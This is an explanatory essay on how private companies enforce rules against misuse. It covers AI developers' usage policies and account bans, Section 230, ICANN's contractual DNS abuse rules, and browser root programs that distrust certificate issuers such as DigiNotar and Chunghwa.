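# Private companies as enforcers of the rules against AI misuse

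## Who can cut off an AI user, and how that power is judged

Private companies enforce most of the everyday rules against AI misuse. A chatbot's developer decides who may hold an account and lists prohibited uses in an acceptable use policy, which is part of its terms. Infrastructure providers, whose services others need to operate online, can also cut a user off under their own terms. They include cloud hosts, app stores, payment processors and domain registrars. Legal scholars call this private ordering. Su and Chan (2025), in *Assembling platform governance as private ordering in the age of generative AI*, use the phrase to stress that the rules are contracts, even though they affect millions of people much as public law does.

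Domain registrars, browser makers and social networks used contracts to remove people long before companies sold access to language models.

### One scam and the companies around it

Suppose someone runs a fake investment adviser: a chatbot on a website that befriends visitors and talks them into sending money.

The developer of the underlying model can see the fraud most clearly. If the operator buys access directly, his instructions and the model's replies pass through the developer's machines, and the developer also has his login and payment card details. It can block his requests, limit how many he makes or close his account, but it cannot take down his website.

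A user may buy access to a model through a cloud host such as Amazon Web Services, or through a smaller reseller. The user's contract is then with that company, which knows who pays the bill and can switch off the model and any servers the user rents from it. How much the developer can still see depends on its agreement with that company, which outsiders can rarely read. Klyman (2024) surveyed 30 AI developers' rules in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* but could not establish how far such agreements alter the developer's own policy. A user may also download a model from a sharing site such as Hugging Face and run it at home. The site has access to the file and the uploader's account, and it can delete the page, but this doesn't affect copies people already have.

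If the scam runs as a phone app, the app store can remove it. The store sees little of the conversations inside the app, so it relies on its own inspection and on complaints. The payment firm sees none of the conversations, but it can see how many people pay, how many dispute the charge, and where the proceeds go. It can stop processing payments or hold the funds, which may hurt a fraudster more than losing access to the model.

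The registrar that sold him the site's domain name has contact details for him, which may be false, and can suspend the name so that browsers no longer find the site. The certificate issuer supplies the digital certificate that browsers check before opening an encrypted connection. It may know little more than that he controlled the domain on the day of issue, and it can revoke the certificate. The browser maker can put a full-page warning in front of the site. It can also stop trusting the certificate issuer, but that harms every other site with a certificate from that issuer.

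Companies that can cut off more of a user's activity tend to know less about it. The AI developer has some chance of telling a swindler from a novelist writing about one, but it can withdraw access only to its own model. The domain registrar can disable the whole site, along with the email and anything lawful under the same domain name, but it knows almost nothing about what happened there.

### Six steps of enforcement

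Whichever company acts, the work breaks down into the same steps.

1. Rule: the company writes down what it forbids, in this case fraud.
2. Detection: software flags the operator's prompts, a victim complains, or another company passes on a tip.
3. Review: a person, or a second piece of software, decides whether the flag is right. Detection systems produce false positives, innocent users or lawful uses that they mark as abuse. A bank that trains its staff to recognise scams would write prompts much like the scammer's.
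4. Sanction: the company warns the user, limits the service, suspends the account or closes it.
5. Appeal: the user asks for a review of the sanction, ideally by someone who did not impose it.
6. Outside report: the company tells someone else what it found. It may publish a threat report on the misuse and the accounts it banned, alert other firms, or pass the user's data to the police.

A company can do some of these well and others very badly. For example, a company with excellent detection but no review will mostly make wrongful bans faster.

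### Why companies do this, and what the law allows

AI companies enforce the rules against misuse partly because they are in the best position to do so. They hold users' prompts, whereas the police would first have to learn that the prompts exist. A company can close an account in minutes, while a court order can take weeks and may have to cross a border. Contract law also lets companies turn away customers who break the terms they accepted at sign-up, within limits such as discrimination law.

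Klyman argues that developers choose their prohibitions largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. He notes that 26 of the 30 policies named misinformation, while only 21 named child harm or child sexual abuse material. The comparison is a little unfair, since all 30 also banned illegal content, which includes abuse material. His stronger evidence is that 16 of the policies forbade customers to use the model to build a competing service. Governments sometimes order companies to act against users. China's 2023 rules, for example, require providers to respond to users' illegal activities with warnings, restrictions and suspensions.

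An American who challenges the loss of an account as censorship will usually fail, because the First Amendment restrains government, not private companies. European law is similar. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds a right for chatbot users to receive information in Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but it is a freedom from interference "by public authority". A user could invoke it against a state that banned a chatbot, but much less easily against a chatbot company that banned the user. The position changes if officials coerced the company into acting. At a Senate hearing on 30 years of Section 230, transcribed by Tech Policy Press, Senator Ted Cruz promised a bill against such pressure, the JAWBONE Act, and promoted his TERMS Act, which would limit how online platforms may use their terms of service to shut people out.

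Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else wrote. It also protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable, "whether or not such material is constitutionally protected" (*47 USCS § 230*). So a web host that takes down the fake adviser's pages has a defence if the operator sues, and a separate defence if a victim sues over pages it failed to take down.

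The model's developer has a weaker claim to protection under Section 230. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), the statute does not protect providers from responsibility for information they have developed themselves, and a chatbot's reply seems to fit that description. An expert who spoke to Fortune (2025) thought the protection "almost certainly" does not extend to AI-generated content, though no court had settled the question. Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote the law, takes the same view, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Miers, a panellist at the same event, replied that AI systems also rank, sort and edit other people's material, which Section 230 has long covered, and that a blanket exclusion would remove protection for those functions. Courts may take a while to decide between these views because, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence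 Update* (2026), many of the first lawsuits over conversational AI rest on theories that do not depend on Section 230.

Section 230 immunity has become less useful even where it applies. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it this immunity. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, objects that services of all sizes will now have to fight long, costly cases before getting them dismissed. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes much the same complaint.

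A developer can therefore face greater liability for leaving an account open than for closing it. If it wrongly closes an account, it faces at most a contract claim under terms it drafted, whereas a scammer's victims may sue it over sentences its own model wrote if it leaves his account open. One would expect this to push companies towards closing doubtful accounts.

### Legitimacy and accountability

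A company can have the legal right to ban someone and still lack legitimacy. Legitimacy here means that the people subject to a rule have good reason to accept the enforcer's right to make and apply it. People usually look for that reason in their consent to the rule-maker, in a fair procedure or in good results.

Users consent to these rules only in a weak sense, since everyone clicks "accept" and hardly anyone reads the terms. Klyman points out that a corporate customer may negotiate a looser licence, while an individual can only take the terms or leave them. Some companies have tried to give the public more say. Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, recruited 1,000 people in the United States to propose and vote on rules for the model. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, take such experiments seriously but doubt that they shift much power,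 because the company still picks the questions and judges which answers are feasible. Anthropic's exercise also concerned how the model should behave, not whose account to close.

A fair procedure would tell the user which rule he broke and on what evidence, and would have someone new review the case. But a scammer who is told exactly what gave him away learns what to hide next time. That is a decent argument for keeping notices brief in fraud cases, but it doesn't justify skipping the second review.

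Good results would mean fewer victims and few false positives. A company might achieve both with almost no procedure, closing accounts within the hour and never explaining why, and many people would forgive that. But the company itself holds the figures that would prove its success.

Accountability, a narrower idea, is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. A company's voluntary threat report does not meet this standard, however candid, because readers cannot demand an answer. Cohen and Suzor name three conditions under which outsiders can effectively contest a company's decisions: the people affected can organise, the company's powers are somewhat separated, and the public has information from independent sources. An ordinary account ban seems to meet none of them. Banned users do not know one another, and one company writes the rule, finds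 the breach, hears the appeal and keeps the evidence. Facebook's owner tried to separate some of its powers by using an outside board for appeals.

### What companies' terms say

Researchers have mostly had to judge AI companies by their published documents. Edwards, Szpotakowski and colleagues (2025), in *Private ordering, generative AI and the ‘platformisation paradigm’*, read the terms of 13 services from early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Nearly all assigned ownership of the output to the user, and nearly all made the user responsible for any copyright infringement in it. Edwards and colleagues saw the companies as presenting themselves as neutral intermediaries, as social networks do, even though the companies' own models produce the text. A 2023 Stanford index of ten leading developers found that all ten published their rules. Klyman recounts that only three disclosed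 how they enforced them, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

Klyman's survey of April 2024 found 127 distinct prohibitions across the 30 policies. Anthropic's policy listed 69 of them, while the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates listed six. There was still little information about enforcement. Eight of 14 developers that supplied transparency reports disclosed whether users could appeal. Google said it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

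Those figures are now dated, but a later study suggests that the contracts have not become much more informative. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as of November 2025. Two people annotated each set of terms against a list of 59 questions, and an adjudicator settled their differences. All six services reserve the right to suspend or terminate a user who breaks the rules. None gives clear criteria for how serious a violation must be, or specifies which violations lead to suspension and which to termination. The terms of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI offer human intervention in those decisions, while those of DeepSeek and Mistral do not. All six services also make the user solely responsible for what the model produces, so a user who asks an innocent question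 and receives a forbidden answer is responsible for that answer under the terms. The study counted only documents that form part of the contract. A company may well have an appeals form that its terms don't mention, but the user then has no contractual right to it.

*Position: AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law* (Calvet-Bademunt, 2026) proposes judging AI providers' usage policies by the tests that states must meet when they restrict speech. Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a restriction must be clear enough to follow, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. Calvet-Bademunt turned these tests into a checklist for rules on disinformation and applied it to eight leading providers' policies as they stood on 21 January 2026. The recurring faults were vague prohibitions, unclear explanations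 of how harm would arise, and little discussion of milder measures.

One objection is that the covenant binds states, not companies. Supporters respond by citing the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. The Global Network Initiative, which promotes rights standards in the technology industry, asks companies to make their best effort to uphold such norms even where national law falls short, but no court enforces that request. The checklist also covers only the wording of rules, so a company with a well-written policy but careless reviewers could pass.

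European Union law has more force. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission announced, in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, that ChatGPT now counts as a very large online search engine, a category with extra duties that begin to apply by January 2027. Edwards and colleagues had thought it unlikely that generative AI fitted the act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list the duties: risk assessments, mitigation measures, independent audits, transparency reports and access to data for researchers. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and it is unclear how far the duties reach into ordinary chat. OpenAI will have to answer to a regulator that can fine it, which is accountability in the full sense, but none of the listed duties gives a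 banned user a hearing.

### Displacement, conflicting rules and collective exclusion

So far each company has acted alone, so if one developer bans the scam operator, he can sign up with a competitor the next day. This is displacement, the movement of banned users to another provider or to a model they can run themselves. Displaced users may mean no harm. Nine of the developers in Klyman's survey banned political content such as campaign material, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not, so a campaign consultant turned away by one of the nine could go to one of those three without breaking a rule.

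Such differences cause trouble for companies that host other developers' models. Amazon Web Services distributed models from seven developers, each with its own policy. Klyman compared policies in pairs by the share of the 127 categories on which they agreed, meaning that both banned the use or neither mentioned it. Anthropic's policy matched those of the other six in fewer than 60% of categories. The measure probably overstates the conflict, because it counts two bans worded differently as a disagreement and because Anthropic's list was so much longer than most. A host could in theory satisfy every developer by applying the strictest rule in each category to every model, but it would then refuse customers some uses that the developer of their chosen model allows.

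Companies can fight displacement by warning each other about abusers, but this creates a risk of collective exclusion. If several firms rely on the same tip or copy one another's decisions, a false positive at one of them can shut an innocent person out of all of them. The bank trainer with the suspicious prompts could easily cope with one mistaken ban. Five at once would be much harder, because the trainer would have to appeal separately to five companies that all trust the same bad information.

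Account bans do not work on open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and run them without an account. Twelve of Klyman's 30 developers released their main models this way. They had slightly more prohibitions on average than the closed developers (24.5 against 20), perhaps because a prohibition is easy to add when nobody expects to enforce it. A developer cannot detect misuse on a computer it has no connection to, and it has no service to withdraw. It could sue under the licence, but such licences generally rest on copyright, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers a trained model at all. Businesses mostly comply with the licences anyway, because their legal departments dislike risk.

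The operator of a fake investment adviser chatbot has no legal department to restrain him. Once he runs his own copy of a model, the only companies that can still stop him are those that host his website, register his domain name and process his payments. These companies don't normally see what the chatbot tells its victims.

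## How ICANN and domain registrars police abuse by contract

The registrar that sold the fake investment adviser his domain name works under a contract with ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers. ICANN is a private non-profit organisation that coordinates the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns a name such as example.com into the numeric address of a machine. The computer scientist Jon Postel did most of this work for decades. ICANN took it over in 1998, as a corporation under Californian law with a mandate from the US government (Lischewski, 2022, *More than Names and Numbers?*). The mandate ended in 2016, partly because distrust of the United States had grown after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of its surveillance. ICANN still has to obey Californian law, but no government now oversees how it runs the directory.

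### A chain of contracts

ICANN's power over domain names comes from contracts. Each generic top-level domain, such as .com or .shop, has a company called a registry that keeps the master list of names under a Registry Agreement with ICANN. Registrars sell the names to the public under another standard contract with ICANN, the Registrar Accreditation Agreement. The customer, or registrant, has a contract only with the registrar or one of its resellers.

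ICANN does not suspend a scammer's domain itself, but it can tell the registrar that its contract requires action. If the registrar still does nothing, ICANN can withdraw the accreditation the registrar needs to sell generic domains. Courts can also order a domain seized, but that power does not come from ICANN.

Country-code domains such as .de and .ru are mostly outside this chain of contracts. Organisations in each country run them, and ICANN mainly checks that requests to change their entries in the directory come from people entitled to make them.

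ICANN can change its rules by renegotiating the standard contracts with the registries and registrars, who then vote on the result. Alternatively, a working group of the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), ICANN's policy body for generic domains, can draft a policy, which binds every registry and registrar once the GNSO's council and ICANN's board adopt it. Registries, registrars, businesses, trademark owners, internet providers and non-commercial users all have seats in the GNSO.

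Governments sit on a separate Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), whose advice ICANN's board may reject. Lischewski sees the committee as almost the only democratic link between ICANN and national electorates, but it has a say in only some decisions.

ICANN's bylaws forbid it from regulating website content beyond its technical mission. They also let people harmed by an ICANN decision ask an independent panel whether the decision broke the bylaws. The panel reviews only ICANN's own actions, so it cannot help a customer whose registrar suspended a domain by mistake.

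### Ukraine's request to cut off Russian domains

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia began its full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister asked ICANN to revoke .ru, .рф and .su, the top-level domains that Russians mainly use, and to help revoke the security certificates of the sites under them (Fedorov, 2022). He also asked it to shut down the DNS root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg, which hold the list of all top-level domains. He argued that propaganda on Russian websites had helped make the war possible, and that without those sites people would look for reliable information elsewhere.

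ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused two days later. In a letter quoted in Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine’s Big Ask*, he wrote that ICANN had no authority to impose sanctions and that agreed policy did not let it disconnect a country's domains on its own initiative. He added that ICANN had to stay neutral "regardless of the provocations", because taking one country's side would permanently damage trust in a shared system.

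ICANN had strong practical reasons to refuse Ukraine's requests. Groothuis, Woodcock, Osman and colleagues (2022) examined each request in *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions*. ICANN can remove only an entire top-level domain, and the people who depend on .ru are almost all Russian-speaking civilians. The Russian military probably ran its own DNS servers, so removing .ru would have affected it little. Russia would probably have set up a rival directory, and other countries might have followed. Shutting down a few root servers would have had no effect, since they hold only copies of public information. Access Now (2022) and other groups warned President Biden that interfering with Russians' internet access would hurt people who were trying to organise against the war.

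These objections are to measures that are too broad, and they do not show that ICANN should always stay neutral. The signatories of the letter on sanctions, who included a serving ICANN director and ICANN's founding president, wanted a more precise measure. They proposed an open process that would decide by consensus whether to list the domains and addresses of the Russian military and its propaganda outlets. Network operators could then choose to block whatever was listed, as they already do with spam. Lischewski, too, thought that neutrality had become much less persuasive. She wanted ICANN to involve its various groups more deeply in such political decisions.

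Marby's point about authority is stronger. ICANN had no rule on sanctions and no procedure for judging a war, and an executive who improvised both under pressure would have found it harder to refuse the next government's request. ICANN does take sides where it has a rule. Since April 2024, for example, it has required registrars to act against phishers, under a rule that the registrars had agreed to beforehand and that applies in every country.

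### The 2024 rules on DNS abuse

Registrars already had to investigate and respond to abuse reports before 2024. CircleID's *Mitigating DNS Abuse and Safeguarding the Internet* (2023) explains that many took this to mean they had to acknowledge a report but not act on the abuse. In December 2022 the registries and registrars offered to negotiate a stricter rule. A year later they approved it, with 80% of the registries' votes and 94% of the registrars' in favour, according to the GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*. The amended contracts took effect on 5 April 2024.

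They contain a closed definition of DNS abuse, which ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations in the Registrar Accreditation Agreement* sets out:

- malware, software that runs on a device without the user's consent and does harm there;
- botnets, networks of infected computers under an attacker's control;
- phishing, which tricks people into revealing passwords, account numbers and the like;
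- pharming, which redirects people to a fraudulent site without their knowledge;
- spam, but only when it delivers one of the other four.

As Domain Name Wire pointed out, the new rules do not cover website content that is unrelated to these abuses. The fake investment adviser may well fall outside them. If his chatbot talks visitors into sending money without asking for a password or installing anything, that is hard to call phishing as ICANN defines it. The new rules would then not require his registrar to suspend his domain, though it could still do so for fraud under its own terms.

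The duty begins when the registrar has "actionable evidence", meaning that the information readily available to it is enough for a reasonable judgement that someone is using the domain for DNS abuse. A good report of a fake bank page would include a screenshot, the name of the bank and the full web address. If a report has little detail, the registrar must still investigate, and it should consider what it can reasonably see for itself, such as the page and the account's activity.

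Once it has the evidence, the registrar must promptly do what is reasonably necessary to stop the abuse "or otherwise disrupt" it. ICANN sets no deadline, but its guidance includes worked examples. In one, a five-day-old domain shows only what looks like a large bank's login screen, and the registrar suspends it within two business days. In another, someone has apparently broken into one franchisee's section of a car dealer chain's site and added a phishing page. The rest of the domain carries the company's email and the other franchisees' pages. The registrar can't disable the phishing page without disabling the whole domain, so it tells the owner to remove the page by a set date, which the word "disrupt" allows.

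Registries have a lighter duty. They must at least pass the evidence to the registrar or take action themselves.

### Two years of enforcement

*Enforcement of Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse Mitigation Requirements* (ICANN, 2025) reports that ICANN opened 192 investigations in the first six months and resolved 154 of them. The investigations led to the suspension of more than 2,700 domains. Nearly all the suspensions came in the first two months, when ICANN (2024) counted 2,528. A few large cases may account for much of the total, so it is a poor measure of how many abusers lost their domains.

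After two years of enforcement against DNS abuse, ICANN's nearly 530 investigations had involved more than 25,000 domains, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement*, a summary of ICANN's figures by the registrar NiceNIC. About two-thirds of the investigations led a registrar or registry to stop the abuse, and another 8% led to steps that disrupted it.

ICANN also sent two notices of breach in the first six months. These are formal warnings, and a company that doesn't fix the problem can lose its contract. One went to a registrar and the other, in July 2024, to the Chinese registry that runs .top, which risked losing the entire top-level domain.

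ICANN's *Contractual Compliance gTLD Registry Audit Report* (2026), which covers 21 top-level domains including .top, describes some of what followed. An unnamed registry in the report had received a notice of breach in July 2024 and was overhauling its abuse procedures when the audit began. The auditors found no deficiencies in the new procedures. This is how the threat of termination should work, with the registry changing its conduct and the owners of legitimate .top domains keeping their names.

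The audit ran from October 2024 to October 2025. ICANN used abuse rankings, blocklists and past complaints to choose the domains, and it reviewed more than 1,800 documents. Twelve of the 21 registries fixed every fault before the audit ended. The other nine still had faults, but these concerned reserved names and the tables that govern non-Latin characters. On abuse, ICANN found that four registries' websites did not clearly give a postal address for reports, and that one registry's statistics left out the actions it had taken. All five fixed these faults before the audit ended.

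ICANN audited the registries by asking for examples of reports they had handled, then checking whether they had acted promptly and whether their explanations fitted the evidence. This can establish that a company has a working procedure, but it doesn't measure how much phishing takes place under its domain, so a registry could be among the worst for abuse and still pass. Some of the audited registries told ICANN that abuse rankings often reflect the number of reports rather than the number of separate cases, and may not account for how quickly a registry responds. They may be right, but outsiders cannot check because ICANN keeps its final report on each registry confidential.

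### One phishing domain and 40 others

Suppose a bank reports a phishing page on a week-old domain, and the owner's account at the registrar holds 40 other names.

Today the registrar must examine the reported domain and, if the bank is right, suspend it. The GNSO's *DNSAM PDP 1 Initial Report* (2026) explains that the contract does not require the registrar to look at the other 40, so the phisher can keep using each of them until someone reports it. If the registrar takes two business days over each report, the phisher will rarely be without a working site.

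In a report published on 18 August 2026, a GNSO working group proposed requiring registrars to check for associated domains. Once a registrar had actionable evidence that a domain was being used for DNS abuse, it would have to look promptly for related names and investigate whether the owner was using those for abuse too. It might look for names that are in the same account, follow the same pattern or share technical infrastructure. It would need to consult only information it can reasonably reach in its normal work. It would not have to ask other registrars, so the check would miss any names the owner held with them.

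Suppose a customer owns 40 domain names and bought 30 of them on one afternoon. All 30 are misspelled bank names, and ten already show the same fake login page. The registrar would now find those ten and have to act on them under the 2024 rule. The proposal would also make it investigate the other 20 misspelled names, but it keeps investigation separate from any decision to suspend. Those sites are still empty, and a suspicious name alone is weak evidence of abuse, so a cautious registrar might watch them. The customer's remaining ten names, perhaps old hobby sites, may have nothing to do with the scheme.

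Suppose instead that the account belongs to a web designer who registers domains for her clients. One client is the phisher, and the other 40 names belong to bakeries and dentists. In its guidance, the working group warns of "over-association", where names appear linked because they share a reseller or a privacy service although different people control them. If someone has merely hacked the reported domain, the registrar does not have to make the check. But the guidance on over-association uses "should" rather than "must", which gives registrars more latitude. It also fell short of full consensus because ICANN's At-Large Advisory Committee, which represents ordinary internet users, objected.

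Registrars could draw on outside reports when they decide which names belong together, and many such reports rely on blocklists. In a message to the working group's mailing list, Farzaneh (2026) likened blocklist entries to hearsay and asked for facts about what someone had actually done with the domain. A listing is a reasonable ground for investigating a name, but a registrar that suspended names on that ground alone would soon suspend legitimate ones.

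The burden looks modest for most registrars. They already know which names are in an account, and checking 40 names once should take less work than handling 40 separate reports. The working group proposed no fixed deadline or checklist, but registrars would have to document their process and be able to show ICANN what they did, largely from records they already keep. A small registrar with many resellers would have more trouble. The flexible standard would also let an unwilling registrar check only a few names and call that proportionate.

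The web designer has more to lose, because if the registrar wrongly suspends all 41 names, her clients lose their websites and email. None of the eight recommendations gives her a right to notice or an appeal. In its human rights assessment, the working group expected only limited harm, since checks would start from evidence and have to comply with the law. According to the GAC, the NetBeacon Institute, which studies DNS abuse, proposed in 2025 that ICANN also develop a way for registrants to challenge mistaken suspensions. CircleID's *Looking Ahead ICANN's Upcoming Policy on DNS Abuse Mitigation* likewise called for due process for people who lose their domains. The GNSO's council prioritized associated-domain checks and limits on automated bulk registration.

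ICANN can demand an explanation from a registrar that does too little about abuse, and can end its contract, but there is no comparable procedure for a registrar that suspends too many domains. A customer whose domain is wrongly suspended must usually complain to the registrar or go to court. Associated-domain checks would add to this imbalance, but they still seem worth having, because most of the harm comes from suspending a domain, not from checking it. If registrars needed separate evidence for each domain they suspended, and had to tell the owner what it was, the designer's other clients would be fairly safe. The proposal went out for 40 days of public comment, and the GNSO's council and ICANN's board must both approve a final version before it binds any registrar.

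### Rules shaped by the companies that follow them

Critics can fairly say that the registries and registrars had too much control over their own rules. They offered to negotiate, agreed the text with ICANN and then voted on it. ICANN invited public comments in 2023 but put the original text to the vote. In 2021 its board had rejected a recommendation from a review of ICANN's security work to include experts on abuse and security in the negotiating team. It also rejected a proposal to give companies 30 days to bring their share of abusive domains below a set threshold. The GAC acknowledged that the board had procedural grounds for these rejections. Still, registrars make money by selling names, and the contract they negotiated contains no target for reducing abuse.

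Progress has been slow, too. The GAC was already calling for concrete steps in October 2020, but registrars had no duty to stop or disrupt abuse until April 2024. They are unlikely to have to check a phisher's other domains before 2027.

ICANN has also rarely used its severest penalty, termination, against abuse. It sent termination notices to eleven registrars in April 2026, but *Contractual Compliance Report* (Hedlund, 2026) attributes the earlier breach notices mainly to unpaid fees. ICANN received 4,420 new abuse complaints that month, compared with a monthly average of 1,030 over the previous year. Of the complaints it received on all subjects, 93.8% were invalid, meaning that they concerned matters outside the contracts. Complainants may be careless, and ICANN has responded with guides and a webinar for them, but the contracts may also leave out much of what people want help with.

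Defenders of the narrow rule reply that it is easier to enforce across many countries. Registrars in China, Italy and the United States can agree on what phishing is, but they would not agree on disinformation. They are also badly placed to judge disinformation when all they can do is switch off an entire domain. Industry consent also helped, because the vote bound companies that had been content to acknowledge reports and do nothing. The GAC itself called the amendments "timely and relevant", though only as a first step, and *ICANN’s anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, from the Dutch national registry SIDN, is also favourable. Policy-making has become faster too. The working group on associated domains first met in March 2026 and published its proposals in August, about six months ahead of its target.

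ICANN can now act against companies it previously had to tolerate, but it is still unknown whether internet users see less phishing as a result. ICANN's board has warned that enforcement figures cannot measure the overall effect of the amendments, because ICANN sees only the cases that reach it. CADE's *ICANN updates data on DNS abuse enforcement* adds that complaints can rise without an increase in abuse, and cases without stronger enforcement.

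Better evidence may come from a programme that ICANN presented to the industry in April 2026 in its *Proactive DNS Abuse Mitigation Enforcement Framework* (2026). Each quarter, ICANN would pick about five to seven registries or registrars with signs of high abuse or slow responses, without waiting for a complaint. It would then track for two quarters whether abusive domains reported to them stayed online for less time.

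## How browsers remove trust from certificate issuers

The fake investment adviser's website also needs a certificate, and he can get one without lying. A website certificate is a signed file that ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. He shows the issuer that he controls the domain, typically by putting a file the issuer specifies on the site, and the issuer signs the certificate. When a visitor arrives, the site sends her browser the certificate and proves that it holds the matching key, and the browser encrypts the connection. She then knows that she has reached the site named in the address bar and that nobody along the way can read or alter what she sends, but not whether the site's owner is honest.

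A browser accepts a certificate only if it can trace the signature to an issuer on a list that comes with the software. The list includes dozens of issuers from all over the world, and with few exceptions each of them can vouch for any domain. Even if a Portuguese bank buys its certificate from the most careful issuer, browsers would still accept a certificate in the bank's name from any of the others that can vouch for its domain, however careless.

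In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and made more than 500 false certificates, including one that covered all of Google's sites, although Google had never been DigiNotar's customer. Someone then used that certificate to intercept Gmail connections, almost all of them in Iran. DigiNotar noticed the break-in in July but did not tell the browser makers, who found out in late August after a user in Iran asked about a warning in Chrome. Chrome had a built-in list of the issuers allowed to vouch for Google. The browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, and the company went bankrupt in September.

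### Common rules, separate lists

Certificate issuers and browser makers vote on common rules for issuers, called the Baseline Requirements, through a voluntary group called the CA/Browser Forum. The rules cover matters such as how an issuer must check a domain and how fast it must revoke a faulty certificate. The Forum's *Bylaws* disclaim any "regulatory or industry powers" over members or anyone else, so it cannot remove an issuer from a browser.

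Browser and operating-system makers hold the second power through their root programs, the processes they use to choose which issuers their software trusts. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each run one, and each decides independently. Their policies require issuers to follow the Forum's rules, which is why issuers take those rules seriously. A browser maker only has to ship a software update to stop trusting an issuer, whereas ICANN has to end a contract to remove a registrar.

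Browser makers can also add their own rules. Google updated Chrome's policy in February 2025 to favour certificates that serve only to identify websites. Within weeks, Hong Kong's official issuer announced in Hongkong Post's *Updating e-Cert (Server) to comply with Chrome Root Program Policy* (2025) that it would change its certificates to match. Google later gave issuers until March 2027 to drop the other main use, client authentication, according to DigiCert's *Removing the client authentication EKU from public TLS certificates*.

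An issuer that loses a browser's trust can still vote on the common rules for issuers. Google stopped trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, a Taiwanese company, in August 2025. The results of the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC102* (2026) show that Chunghwa was still voting on those rules in July 2026.

### Three attempts to shorten certificates

To pass in the Forum, a proposal needs at least two-thirds of the issuers' votes and at least 50% plus one of the browser makers' votes, not counting abstentions. Either group can therefore block a common rule that the other wants.

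In 2019 a Google employee proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to roughly a year. An issuer could also reuse its check of a domain for up to 825 days before issuing another certificate, so a mistake could last four and a half years. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019) records that all seven voters on the browser side supported the change, while 11 issuers voted for it, 20 voted against and two abstained. The proposal failed because it needed the votes of 21 issuers. Chunghwa and the North American issuer Entrust were among those that voted against it.

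Apple imposed the limit anyway, announcing in February 2020 that its software would reject any certificate issued from 1 September that was valid for more than 398 days. No issuer could sell a certificate that failed on every iPhone, so the 20 that had voted no had to comply. The Forum later wrote the same limit into its own rules.

Five years later Apple proposed a maximum of 47 days, phased in between March 2026 and March 2029. This time 25 issuers voted in favour, none voted against and five abstained, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). All four browser makers also voted in favour. At least six of the issuers that voted in favour, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, had opposed the much milder cut in 2019.

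The issuers may have changed their minds. The arguments in the ballot are good. A certificate is accurate on the day of issue and grows less reliable as domains change hands and keys leak. Revocation is supposed to deal with this, but browsers often cannot check quickly whether a certificate has been revoked, while every browser can read an expiry date. Issuers had also learned in 2020 that a no vote would not stop Apple, and a ballot at least let them argue about the timetable, which they could not have done if Apple had just announced the limit again. We cannot tell from the vote alone how much of the support came from issuers who agreed with the change rather than from those who were resigned to it.

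### The removal of Chunghwa and Netlock

Chunghwa ran a certificate service for Taiwan's government under a contract with the Ministry of Digital Affairs. On 19 March 2024 the service learned that Chrome's staff had found three faulty certificates. It looked further and found about 6,450, all issued since a new version of the rules took effect in September 2023. The service had made a tiny mistake by marking the field that lists a certificate's permitted uses as "critical", which the new rules forbade. Its staff had noticed the mistake two weeks earlier and corrected the setting for new certificates, but left the old ones in place.

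The rules gave the service five days to revoke all 6,450 certificates, but it took until mid-May. The service explained the delay in *Chunghwa Telecom* (2024), a public incident thread opened by a representative with the username tmkuo. It said that supervisors at every level of a government agency had to approve a replacement, that some agencies had to hire a contractor to install it, and that the service had no software for renewing so many certificates at once. It also argued that missing the deadline would do less harm than meeting it.

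In May 2024 the service found another 12,911 faulty certificates, this time with a wrong country code, and it again missed the deadline for revoking them by weeks. The Stack (2025) reported Chunghwa's claim that revoking them on time could crash air traffic control and paralyse healthcare facilities. Commenters replied that Chunghwa's own policies forbade using these certificates for flight control.

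The deadline matters even for harmless errors because meeting it prepares issuers for emergencies. In Chunghwa's case, no key had leaked, and a wrong country code endangers nobody. But after a breach like DigiNotar's, an issuer may have to replace thousands of certificates within a day, and one that needs eight weeks for harmless errors is unlikely to manage it. The technical work is small. Nick France of Sectigo, a rival issuer, told The Stack that revoking a certificate takes one click of a button, and that a customer with automated systems can install a new one in seconds.

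The strict deadline does create work for people who did nothing wrong. In July 2026 the Greek issuer HARICA found that it had broken its own certificate policy. CESNET told Czech universities and research institutes in *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) that every server certificate issued under the scheme since 27 March would stop working on Saturday 25 July, including some that were five days old.

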